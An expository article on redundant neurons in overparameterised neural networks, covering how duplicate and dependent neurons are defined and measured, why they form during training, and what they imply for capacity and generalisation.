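# Redundant neurons in overparameterised neural networks: how they are measured, why they form, and what they do to capacity and generalisation

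## Neurons, width and the question of wasted capacity

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Much of the computation happens in hidden neurons, small units arranged in layers between the input and the output. After training, many neurons in a wide layer often compute nearly the same thing. Researchers disagree about whether these redundant neurons are wasted capacity, in which case a smaller or more varied network would do better, or part of the reason very large networks do so well on data not used in training.

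### A network as a sum of neurons

The simplest network in which the question comes up has a single hidden layer. (The usual name for it is a two-layer network, because it has two layers of weights.) For an input $x$ its output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k)+c .$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Neuron $k$ multiplies each number by one of its input weights $w_k$, sums the products and a constant $b_k$ (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ (the activation function) to the total. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by its output weight $a_k$ and sums over all $m$ neurons, where $m$ is the width of the layer.

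Most work on redundancy uses the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU neuron's output is therefore flat on one side of a line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) and has a constant slope on the other, and the network's output is a surface with at most $m$ straight folds. Tanh, an older choice, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

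Now take two ReLU neurons without biases. One has input weights $2w$ and output weight 3, the other has input weights $w$ and output weight 1. Together they contribute

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2w\cdot x)+1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)=7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x).$$

Two ReLU neurons can be replaced by one if the input weights of one are a positive multiple of the other's. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives the general rule that, for any $\alpha>0$, $a_1\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha w\cdot x)+a_2\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)=(\alpha a_1+a_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. This holds because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, if $\alpha=2$, $a_1=3$ and $a_2=1$, one neuron with output weight 7 can replace the two on every possible input. When $w\cdot x$ is 5, the left side is 30 + 5 and the right side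 is 7 × 5, and when $w\cdot x$ is negative, both sides are zero. If the neurons have biases, the biases must be in the same proportion as the input weights.

Tanh lacks that property. With $z = w\cdot x$, the sum $3\tanh(2z)+\tanh(z)$ behaves like $7z$ near zero but levels off at 4 for large $z$, whereas $7\tanh(z)$ levels off at 7. The only single tanh neuron that matches the pair's slope at zero and its limit is $4\tanh(1.75z)$, which gives 3.77 at $z=1$ where the pair gives 3.65, so no choice of weights makes the merger exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, builds on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann that lists every case in which a tanh network of this kind has more neurons than it needs: an output weight is zero, a neuron's input weights are all zero, or two neurons have input weights and biases that are either equal or exactly opposite. The pair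 with input weights $2w$ and $w$ fits none of these cases. Two tanh neurons that both have input weights $w$ do merge exactly, since $3\tanh(z)+\tanh(z)=4\tanh(z)$.

### Kinds of redundant neuron

From here on, duplicate neurons are neurons in the same layer whose input weight vectors, including the bias, point in the same direction, so that their outputs are equal or proportional. For tanh, the vectors must also have the same length. Removing a duplicate without changing the network's output requires adding its contribution to the output weight of the neuron that stays. If the first neuron of the ReLU pair above is deleted without this adjustment, the pair's contribution drops from $7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ to $1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$.

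A neuron can also be superfluous without resembling any other. Any number $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, so for two unrelated weight vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}((u+v)\cdot x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-(u+v)\cdot x).$$

In a layer that holds all six of these neurons, the one on the left is linearly dependent on the other five, because it is a weighted sum of them. No two of the six point in the same direction, so a search for duplicates would find none. Such dependence is unavoidable when a layer has more neurons than the data set has examples. Each neuron's outputs on $n$ examples form a list of $n$ numbers, and at most $n$ such lists can be linearly independent. In a layer of 1,000 neurons evaluated on 600 examples, at least 400 neurons have outputs that are weighted sums of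 the remaining neurons' outputs on those examples, however varied the layer's weights are.

Inactive neurons are the simplest case. If $w_k\cdot x+b_k$ is negative for every input in the data, a ReLU neuron always outputs zero. Its gradient (the signal training uses to adjust its weights) is also zero, so training does not change it. Xu and colleagues call these static neurons. Deleting one leaves the network's outputs on that data unchanged. A neuron is prunable if deleting it, without adjusting the rest of the network, does not significantly change the network's output. Inactive neurons are always prunable, but duplicates with sizeable output weights usually are not.

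These categories still miss some redundancy. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, give a network of four ReLU neurons with input weights $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ and output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. It computes $(u+v)\cdot x$, which two neurons with input weights $u+v$ and $-(u+v)$ could also compute. Yet none of the four neurons is a duplicate or a weighted sum of the others, and the smaller network has to use neurons with a new direction. A measure that depends only on the function covers such cases. The effective width, which Farrugia-Roberts calls the rank, is the number of neurons in the narrowest network that computes the same function. For ReLU networks, the number of folds nearly determines it. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, proved that a function with $n$ fold hyperplanes needs $n$, $n+1$ or $n+2$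 neurons. If a network 1,000 neurons wide computes a function with five folds, a network with at most seven neurons could compute the same function.

Farrugia-Roberts points out that weights allowing an exact reduction are so rare that a random draw would practically never produce them. If trained networks come close to such weights, training must have moved them there. The gathering of neurons into a few groups of similar neurons during training is called condensation.

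### Why width is a puzzle

Training error is a network's error on the examples used to train it, and test error is its error on examples held back from training. In the textbook account, the best network size is a compromise. A network that is too small cannot capture the pattern in the data, while one that is too large also fits accidents such as mislabelled examples, so its test error should rise even as its training error goes to zero. On this view, test error should be worst beyond interpolation, the point at which the network fits its training data with practically no error. A network with more parameters than it needs to reach that point is overparameterised.

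In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained increasingly wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without explicit regularisation. Thirty-two neurons were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as they added more. To rule out the possibility that wider networks were simply better at representing digits, they trained a network with four hidden neurons and replaced every label in the data with its output, so that four neurons could in principle get everything right. Test error still fell as they added neurons beyond the number needed for zero training error, even when they made five percent of the labels random.

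Recent results look similar. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained four-layer networks on 10,000 MNIST images. At width 32 (27,562 parameters), training accuracy reached 100% and test accuracy was 95.4%. At width 512 (932,362 parameters), test accuracy was 96.9%. Most of that gain was already present at width 128, and doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 added nothing. Test accuracy therefore improved modestly with width and then levelled off, rather than declining as the textbook account predicts.

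The improvement also depends on how the network is trained. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes one-hidden-layer MNIST networks whose test error fell between widths of 50 and 1,000 and then rose again. At widths from 4,000 to 8,000, the training error was still zero but the test error was very large. Changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and training for 4,000 passes through the data brought the test error back down. Wide networks can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, and the test error depends on which of these fits the training procedure reaches.

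As a network grows, its test error can follow the textbook U shape up to a peak at the interpolation threshold (the smallest size that permits an exact fit to the training data), then fall again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this pattern double descent. With 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, they found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, one per image and class, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. Their explanation is that a network at the threshold has barely enough freedom to fit every example and can do so only with an irregular curve, while a larger network has many exact fits available, and training tends towards one with small weights and a smoother shape. The peak does not always appear. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test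 error most often falls steadily, and that double descent appears when wrong labels are added. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, found that a well-tuned penalty on large weights can suppress it, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models.

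### What "capacity" can mean

Whether a copied neuron wastes capacity depends on what capacity is, and the literature uses the word for at least four things.

Capacity can mean nominal capacity, which is what the architecture can represent under some setting of its weights. A duplicate neuron doesn't change this. With different weights, the network could still represent everything a network of its width can, but its current weights use less of that capacity.

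Capacity can mean how much arbitrary data the network can memorise. Xia and Xu cite a theorem by Pinkus that $n$ neurons suffice to fit any $n$ data points exactly, whatever their target values. The VC dimension, a classical measure in learning theory, is similarly the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Both quantities range over all weight settings, so copies in one particular trained network don't change them either. They shrink only if something forces the copies to stay equal, because a layer of $m$ neurons with one pair tied together can do no more than a layer of $m-1$.

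In a third use, capacity means the complexity of the function that the network has learned. Copies matter here because they make that function simpler than the number of neurons suggests. The network with the 3-and-1 pair has the same effective width as the network with the single 7. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is the kind of capacity that affects test error. He measures it by how much the trained network can be compressed, and calls the number of parameters a poor proxy. He adds that many large language models are not overparameterised, given how much data they train on.

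Finally, duplicate neurons may reduce a network's capacity to learn something new later, which researchers call plasticity. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proved that neurons with identical outputs and identical error signals receive identical corrections, so gradient descent can never separate them. In a two-layer network, this requires the copies to have equal output weights as well as equal input weights. The 3-and-1 pair would generally drift apart, because the correction to a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight. In fully connected networks, a single training step with added noise a hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. In vision transformers, a larger type of image model, the copies separated but did not move far apart. When Joudaki and colleagues trained several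 kinds of network on 40 image-recognition tasks in a row, the share of dead or duplicate neurons rose as the ability to fit new tasks fell. This is a correlation, and because the count includes dead neurons, it is hard to say how much of the decline the duplicates account for.

### Two intuitions

Xia and Xu show that two neurons can replace four, and call the smaller network "more efficient and desirable". Many engineers would readily agree. Every copy takes up memory and computing time, and a larger output weight on the neuron it duplicates could replace its contribution. By this reasoning, if a layer has room for 100 different features but holds five, each in twenty copies, 95 places are wasted, and some method for making the neurons differ ought to put them to use.

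The opposite intuition is that copying may help a wide network generalise. If a very wide network fits its data perfectly and still does well on new examples, something must be keeping it from using all its freedom, and copying could be the cause. Xu and colleagues observe that a network whose neurons have gathered into groups can behave like a much narrower one. It still has the wide network's many starting points for training, but it learns a function with few folds. Filling the other 95 places with distinct neurons would then add folds, perhaps to fit noise.

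Defenders of redundancy often say that many similar neurons average out one another's errors. Averaging can do this for whole networks. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image classifiers on purely random labels, where the best strategy is to give each of the ten classes equal probability, for a loss of about 2.303. Near the interpolation threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659. Averaging the predictions from eight separate runs of a noisier training method brought the loss to 2.303.

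Unlike those runs, copies within a layer do not have independent random starts. If $m$ estimates each have error variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance $s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$. With independent errors, $\rho=0$ and the variance is $s^2/m$. Exact copies make the same errors, so $\rho=1$ and their average is no better than a single neuron. Any benefit from averaging within a layer therefore has to come from neurons that are similar but not identical.

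## How redundancy is measured, and why the measures disagree

Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a neuron, so anyone counting redundant neurons has to decide how similar two neurons must be, and in what respect. Researchers use at least seven measures, and a neuron can be redundant by one measure but not by another.

### Comparing neurons in pairs

The cheapest measure needs only the weights. The cosine similarity of two neurons' input weight vectors is

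$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the vector. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If the bias counts as one more weight, a value of 1 picks out exactly the duplicate neurons in a ReLU layer, but too many pairs in a tanh layer, because it ignores length.

Values below 1 are harder to interpret. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt d$. A value of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable for filters with nine weights, but about ten times the chance level for neurons with 1,000 inputs. *Meta Expert* (2026), which measures redundancy among experts (blocks of neurons that a model switches on selectively), avoids plain cosine similarity because that measure shrinks towards zero in high dimensions.

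Correlation compares what the neurons do on data. If $h_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ across a dataset,

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_i,h_j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(h_j)}} .$$

Before the activation function, the correlation between two neurons' outputs equals $w_i^\top\Sigma w_j/\sqrt{(w_i^\top\Sigma w_i)(w_j^\top\Sigma w_j)}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. This is the cosine similarity of their weights, with each direction weighted by how much the data vary along it. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so two neurons can have very different weights on those pixels and still produce identical outputs. Xu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the weights of 32 filters in a small MNIST network, and also to compare the filters' outputs on 70,000 images. The filters formed more pronounced groups when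 compared by their outputs.

Researchers disagree about how to treat negative correlations. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) averages absolute values, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions count as redundant. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026), a study of language models, sets negative correlations to zero, and it correlates the neurons' contributions to the loss instead of their outputs. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the next layer's weights can change. If they can, flipping a sign lets one neuron replace the other, but if they are fixed, the replacement pushes the output in the wrong direction. The correlation also depends on whether it is measured before or after the activation function. For normally distributed inputs, neurons with weights $w$ and $-w$ have a correlation of −1 before the ReLU and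 about −0.47 after it.

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) convert each correlation into $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{ij}^2)$, the information two neurons share if their outputs are jointly Gaussian. This quantity is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.96 at 0.99 and infinite at 1, so an average over pairs mostly reflects the pairs that are almost perfectly correlated.

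Pairwise correlations can also miss a linearly dependent neuron. If a neuron's output is the sum of the outputs of 100 other neurons, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.1.

### Measuring a whole layer

Measures for whole layers start from a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, count as non-redundant the largest set of neurons whose outputs are linearly independent. The size of that set is the rank of the table. Since the slightest noise makes every column independent, they relax the definition with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the layer's outputs vary most. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_m$ are the variances along these directions, the layer needs

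$$k=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}\ \ge 0.95\Big\}$$

components, and the other $m-k$ neurons count as redundant.

Effective rank avoids the fixed cut-off. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$,

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, this measure equals $k$. The idea comes from Roy and Vetterli (2007), but later papers use different versions. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) computes $p_i$ from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these variances. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the variance-based version with the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is never the larger of the two. Values from different papers are therefore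 comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

Both the component count and the effective rank give little weight to small groups. Suppose 100 neurons of equal variance form five uncorrelated groups of exact copies, so that the layer computes five different things whatever the group sizes. If each group has 20 neurons, the effective rank is 5. If one group has 96 neurons and the other four have one each, the effective rank falls to 1.25, and a single component is enough to pass the 95% threshold.

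Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, test how well a random subset of neurons stands in for its whole layer. They fit the linear map that best predicts all outputs $h_i$ from those of the subset and, with $\hat h_i$ for the predictions, compute

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(h_i-\hat h_i)}{\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(h_i)} .$$

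Doimo and colleagues then correlate the prediction errors $h_i-\hat h_i$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of these errors, the correlation between the errors of neurons $i$ and $j$ is $C_{ij}/\sqrt{C_{ii}C_{jj}}$, and they average its absolute value over all pairs. When several neurons have correlated errors, the subset has missed a feature that those neurons share. A high $R^2$ with uncorrelated errors suggests that the subset captures all the shared features and misses only what is specific to each neuron. They describe such subsets as clones that differ by random noise.

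A clone in this sense is a group of neurons, and none of them has to be a copy of a neuron outside the group. The word "noise" can also mislead, because a trained network without randomness computes each error as a fixed function of the input, and the $R^2$ does not rule out that the next layer uses that error.

### Deleting neurons

None of these measures takes the output weights into account. Deletion does. Casper and colleagues switch off a random set $S$ containing a share $p$ of the neurons, change nothing else, and record how many of $n$ test examples keep their predicted label:

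$$q(p)=\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\tfrac1n\,\#\{i:\ \hat y_{-S}(x_i)=\hat y(x_i)\}\Big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the full network's prediction and $\hat y_{-S}$ is its prediction without the neurons in $S$. The network's prunability is the largest share $p$ of neurons that can be deleted while at least 80% of the predicted labels stay the same. The neurons are deleted at random because finding the largest harmless set is computationally intractable. The result is an average over sets and doesn't identify which neurons are dispensable.

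Doimo and colleagues instead measure test accuracy using random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer, with 500 subsets of each size. Accuracy is a weaker test of whether the network still computes the same function, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of the images. Comparing predicted labels can also miss changes. If a layer consists of large groups of duplicate neurons with similar output weights, deleting a random half of each group roughly halves every class's score, usually without changing which class scores highest.

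### Where rank and deletion clash

Suppose two neurons both have the output $u$, and their output weights are 51 and −49. Together they contribute $51u-49u=2u$. One of them is redundant by rank, because a single neuron with output weight 2 would make the same contribution. But deleting either neuron ruins the output, because it leaves $-49u$ or $51u$ instead of $2u$.

Casper and colleagues call this weight balancing. A pair with output weights $\tfrac12(\theta+b)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-b)$ contributes $\theta u$ whatever $b$ is (here $\theta=2$ and $b=100$), so increasing $b$ can make the damage from deletion arbitrarily large without changing the function. They constructed the example to prove that redundancy and prunability are different properties. Training with weight decay would work against such a pair, because its squared output weights sum to 5,002, compared with 2 for a pair with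 output weights of 1 and 1.

Conversely, a neuron can be unlike every other neuron in its layer and have an output weight of zero. It counts as non-redundant by cosine similarity, correlation and rank, but deleting it doesn't change the network's output. Casper and colleagues build a network of this kind by doubling the number of neurons in each layer, with the new neurons unrelated to one another and given output weights of zero. Half the neurons can then be pruned, although the additions created no redundancy.

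Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, define a score that connects the two views. If $D_i$ is the change in the network's output when component $i$ is deleted, and $D_{i\to j}(\alpha)$ is the change when component $j$ is also multiplied by $\alpha$ to compensate, the score is

$$S_{i\to j}=1-\frac{\min_\alpha D_{i\to j}(\alpha)}{D_i}.$$

For the pair with weights 51 and −49, deleting the first neuron and multiplying the second by $-2/49$ restores the contribution $2u$. The score is 1, although the neuron would count as indispensable under plain deletion.

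### Three measures on four neurons

In a small example, a layer has three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either +1 or −1, and the dataset contains each of the eight combinations once. Neurons A and B both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, C computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and D computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$. Their output weights are 51, −49, 1 and 0, so the network computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. It labels an example positive if this sum exceeds 1.5.

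*Cosine similarity.* The value is 1 for A and B and 0 for the other five pairs. The layer has one duplicate.

*Effective rank.* Each neuron outputs 0 on half the examples and 1 on the other half, so each has a variance of ¼. A and B vary together and the others independently, which gives variances of ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 along the principal directions. These already sum to 1, so

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\big(\tfrac12\log 2+\tfrac14\log 4+\tfrac14\log 4\big)=2^{1.5}\approx 2.83 .$$

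The version with singular values gives 2.96 and the participation ratio 2.67. The component count at 95% is three, which makes one neuron redundant.

*Deletion.* The results depend on what counts as a change, and on whether the remaining output weights and the constant may adjust afterwards:

| Deleted neuron | Mean squared change in output | Same, after refitting | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
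| A | 1,300.5 | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| B | 1,200.5 | 0 | 0 of 8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Two neurons are enough to compute this function, one for $x_1$ with output weight 2 and one for $x_2$, so the effective width is two. The rank is three because it counts D. Exact deletion without refitting also leaves three neurons, but it removes D and keeps both A and B. B looks dispensable when judged by labels, even though removing it raises the output from 2 or 3 to 51 or 52 on half the examples.

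The same layer shows why the correlation of the errors is useful. C and D reconstruct themselves but carry no information about A or B, so $R^2$ is 0.5. The errors for A and B are perfectly correlated because the subset misses the feature $x_1$. A and C together give an $R^2$ of 0.75 and fail to reconstruct only D.

Multiplying A's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function and all the cosine similarities unchanged, but raises A's variance from ¼ to 25. One principal component then accounts for 98% of the variance, so three of the four neurons are redundant by the component count, and the effective rank falls to 1.12. Dividing each neuron's output by its standard deviation first brings the effective rank back to 2.83, but gives a barely active neuron as much weight as a very active one. Safaai and colleagues encountered this problem in real image classifiers.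 Rescaling the filters while compensating in the next step (batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's output) changed the rankings of their raw scores, but scores computed after that step stayed stable.

### Information about a target

Partial information decomposition looks at what neurons reveal about a target $T$, such as the correct label. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. For two neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$, the decomposition splits it into information unique to each neuron ($U_1$, $U_2$), shared information that either provides alone ($R$), and synergistic information that only both together provide ($Y$):

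$$I(T;S_1,S_2)=U_1+U_2+R+Y,\qquad I(T;S_1)=U_1+R,\qquad I(T;S_2)=U_2+R .$$

If two neurons both copy a target that is a fair coin flip, each provides one bit about the target, and the pair also provides only one bit because the information is shared. If the target is instead whether two independent fair coin flips differ, and each neuron encodes one flip, neither neuron alone provides any information about the target, but together they provide one bit, which is pure synergy.

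The three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a separate definition of shared information, and researchers have proposed several that conflict. One common choice sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(T;S_1)$ and $I(T;S_2)$. Suppose the target is one of four equally likely labels, and one neuron encodes the first binary digit of the label while another encodes the second. The neurons are independent and encode different facts, yet this definition assigns them one bit of shared information. Using this definition in trained image classifiers, Safaai and colleagues found that a channel's shared information correlated at 0.99 with its own information about the task, but at only about 0.05 with its overlap with other channels. A channel can therefore score high on "redundancy" about the label when nothing else in its layer could replace it.

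Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, applied the decomposition to whole layers, treating every neuron as a separate source. Their summary score is the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label. A layer with one dedicated neuron per label scores 1. A layer of identical neurons that each reveal the label completely also scores 1, so the score does not measure how many copies a layer contains.

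The method also works only for tiny layers. A decomposition over five neurons has 7,579 parts, and one over six has more than 7.8 million. Analysing five neurons drawn from a wider layer doesn't solve this problem, because information that looks synergistic within the sample may be available from a single neuron outside it. Merging neurons into groups of $d$ and treating each group as one source is sounder, because it determines the true score to within a factor of $d$. Continuous outputs can also carry infinite information, so Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose neurons have only four or eight output levels.

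### Choices that change the answer

The redundancy count also depends on how much variance the measure may leave unexplained. In the four-neuron layer, lowering the variance threshold from 95% to 75% reduces the component count from three to two. Casper and colleagues report similar trends when they leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained, which supports their comparisons between networks but does not establish how many neurons are redundant in any one network. A component with little variance can also matter to the output. If the second neuron of the 51 and −49 pair outputs $u+\delta$ instead of $u$, the pair contributes $2u-49\delta$, so near-copies can compute something new from a difference that barely affects their correlation.

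How redundant two neurons appear depends on the data used to compare them. Two neurons that output 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, each with independent noise of variance 0.05, have a correlation of 0.83 over equal numbers of dogs and cats, but zero within either class. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy of Hidden Layers in Deep Learning*, measure redundancy by subtracting the information neurons share within classes from the information they share overall. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, use no labels and choose the subset of neurons that best preserves how often each pattern of activity occurs. However, they reduce every output to its sign, so two neurons that are positive on the same examples look identical even if the sizes of their outputs are unrelated.

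In convolutional networks, "neuron" can be defined in more than one way, because each filter produces an output at every position in the image. Casper and colleagues treat a filter as one unit when they measure redundancy, with the positions as extra examples, but they treat every position as a separate unit when they test deletion, so their two counts refer to different kinds of unit.

Refitting measures redundancy by how much of the damage from deleting a component the remaining ones can repair. Safaai and colleagues deleted single channels from trained image classifiers. Where the deletion did noticeable damage, a linear reconstruction of the lost channel from eight others helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the transformer components that combine information from different positions. In an image model, a fixed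 substitute recovered 0.15% of the damage without rescaling and 21.9% when rescaled separately for each input. Cosine similarity did not predict which head would make a good substitute: its rank correlation with their score was −0.005 for the heads' parameters and 0.009 for their contributions. But the best substitute and the best rescaling both varied from input to input, so a high score does not guarantee that a smaller network with fixed weights could do the same job. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) counts directions in the space of all parameters instead of neurons, and there too refitting the output weights closes much of the gap between the count and what pruning achieves.

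### Comparing networks of different widths

Some measures change with width even when the kind of redundancy stays the same. In a layer of $m$ neurons made up entirely of duplicate pairs, with no correlation between pairs, half the neurons are superfluous at any width. But the mean absolute correlation is $1/(m-1)$, which falls from 0.33 for four neurons to 0.001 for 1,000. Searching for each neuron's best substitute tends to give higher scores in larger layers, because they offer more candidates. In four image transformers of increasing size, Chen and colleagues found that the average score of the best substitute rose from 0.34 to 0.60. When they allowed only two candidates per head, the four averages were 0.34, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.37.

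*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) usefully expresses redundancy as a ratio, $1-r_{\mathrm{eff}}/m$, where $r_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective rank and $m$ the number of neurons. The ratio is 0.29 for the four-neuron layer. But it doesn't show whether the number of distinct directions has changed. If a layer grows from 100 to 200 neurons and its effective rank from 50 to 60, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.7 even though the wider layer represents more directions.

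Casper and colleagues report the factor by which the number of redundant or prunable neurons grows when the width doubles. They argue that this factor is two in untrained networks, so any larger factor must come from training. For redundant neurons that baseline is doubtful, because it assumes random neurons have uncorrelated outputs. The outputs of random linear neurons with ten inputs have a rank of at most ten at any width. Widening such a layer from 20 to 40 neurons therefore raises the number of redundant ones from 10 to 30, a factor of three without any training. Measuring the same network before and after training gives a safer baseline.

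| Measure | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of input weights | Do two neurons read their inputs in the same direction? | Data, output weights, and neurons that only a group can replace |
| Correlation of outputs | Do two neurons rise and fall together on this dataset? | Output weights, groups, and small differences that the next layer amplifies |
| Number of principal components | How many directions hold a set share of the layer's variance? | Important directions with little variance; changes when neurons are rescaled |
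| Effective rank | Over how many directions is the variance spread? | Small groups and output weights; changes when neurons are rescaled |
| Accuracy or labels after random deletion | How much can the network lose without adjustment? | Copies that could take over after refitting, and output changes that leave the label alone |
| $R^2$ of linear reconstruction, with correlation of errors | Does a subset contain the features of the whole layer? | Whether the next layer uses what the subset misses |
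| Partial information decomposition | Is information about the label unique, shared or synergistic? | Layers of more than about five neurons; results depend on the definition of "shared" |

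## Proofs about copied neurons: what is lost and what is not

A theorist can insert an exact copy of a neuron into a network and work out what changes. The network's function stays the same, but the loss landscape (the training loss as a function of all the weights) changes, and so do the paths that training can take.

### Splitting a neuron

Take a neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$, and replace it with two neurons that both have input weights $w$. Give them output weights $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$. Then

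$$\gamma a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+(1-\gamma)a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)=a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

for every input, every activation function and every real number $\gamma$. If $a=2$, then $\gamma=\tfrac12$ gives two output weights of 1, and $\gamma=25.5$ gives the pair 51 and −49 from the previous section. As $\gamma$ varies, a single setting of the narrow network's weights becomes a straight line of settings in the wider network, all of which compute the same function.

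Splitting matters for training because gradient descent comes to rest only at critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. A critical point can be a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, or a saddle, where some small change does. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, credit Fukumizu and Amari (2000) with proving that splitting a neuron at a critical point produces a line of critical points.

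The proof is short. Let $e_i$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output (for half the squared error, this is the output minus the target). Before the split, the neuron's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac1n\sum_i e_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac an\sum_i e_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The split does not change the network's outputs, so every $e_i$ stays the same. The output weight of each copy therefore has the same gradient as the original output weight. The input weights of the copies have $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ times the original gradient. If the original gradients were zero, all the new ones are zero too.

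*Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended this to fully connected networks of any depth. The principle states that for every critical point in the loss landscape of a narrower network, the wider network's landscape has a critical point with the same output function. *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) gives a similar result with shallower networks in place of narrower ones.

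The principle covers only the loss on the data. With weight decay, an ordinary split generally stops being a critical point, because each copy's input weights get the full penalty gradient but only a share of the data gradient. ReLU neurons allow a different split, which multiplies all the weights of one copy by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and all those of the other by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This leaves the function and the total penalty unchanged, and the gradient stays zero.

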